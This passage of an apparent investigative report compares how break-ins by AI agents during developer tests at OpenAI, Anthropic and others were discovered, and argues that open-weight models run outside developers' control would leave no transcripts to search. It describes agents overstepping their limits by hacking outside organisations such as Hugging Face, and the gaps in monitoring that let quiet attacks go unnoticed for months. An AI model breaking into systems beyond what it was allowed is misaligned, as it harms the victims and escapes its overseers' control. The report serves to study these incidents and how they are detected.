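|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, the victim | Unusual activity on Hugging Face's systems | About 2 days, and 9 until anyone linked it to OpenAI |
| Anthropic, three incidents | Anthropic | A search of old transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure | Up to about 3 months |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | Anthropic | A gap found while preparing transcripts for METR | About 7 months |
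| Google | Not public | Not public | Not public; confirmed about 4 months after the hacks |
| Meta | Not public | Not public | Not public |

The developers' records were most useful once somebody had a reason to search them. Anthropic found break-ins within two days that the victims had missed for months. It then confirmed, with a far larger search that no victim could have run, that it hadn't overlooked anything as serious. But Anthropic started looking only because of OpenAI's disclosure, which came after a victim had detected an attack. A developer that routinely searched its records would depend less on others to alert it.

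Taken together, the cases also give less reason to think victims will notice a break-in than the Hugging Face attack does alone. Hugging Face is a technology company with its own AI-assisted security system, and it faced hundreds of agents at once. In each of Anthropic's incidents, a single agent worked alone, mostly using basic methods. Quieter attacks on less well-defended organisations may often go unnoticed.

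### If the models had run elsewhere

All these models ran in tests that the developer or its contractor had set up, so the developer could search the transcripts and stop the tests.

If a criminal had instead downloaded an open-weight model and used it to attack Hugging Face in the same way, Hugging Face could still have detected the intrusion, studied it with GLM-5.2 and shut the agents out. The server name in its records might have led investigators to a company that rented out the computers, and that company could have switched them off. The model's developer would have had no alert on 19 July, no credentials to match on 20 July and no chains of thought to read.

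A quiet attack like those in Anthropic's tests would be even harder to discover. The first two victims Anthropic reached learned of the break-ins because the company had transcripts and chose to search them. If a downloaded copy of a model had carried out the break-ins, only whoever was running it would have had the transcripts.
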